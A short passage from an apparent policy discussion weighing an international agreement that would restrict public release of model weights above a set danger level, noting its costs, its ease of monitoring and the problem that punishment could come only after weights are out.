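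Governments could write such a rule into an agreement, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for experiment and can take a long time to negotiate. An agreement that covered only the release of weights for models that test above a set danger level would avoid some of these drawbacks. It would also be easier to monitor than most arms control, because everyone can see a public release. However, other countries could punish a developer's government only after the release, when the weights could no longer be recalled.
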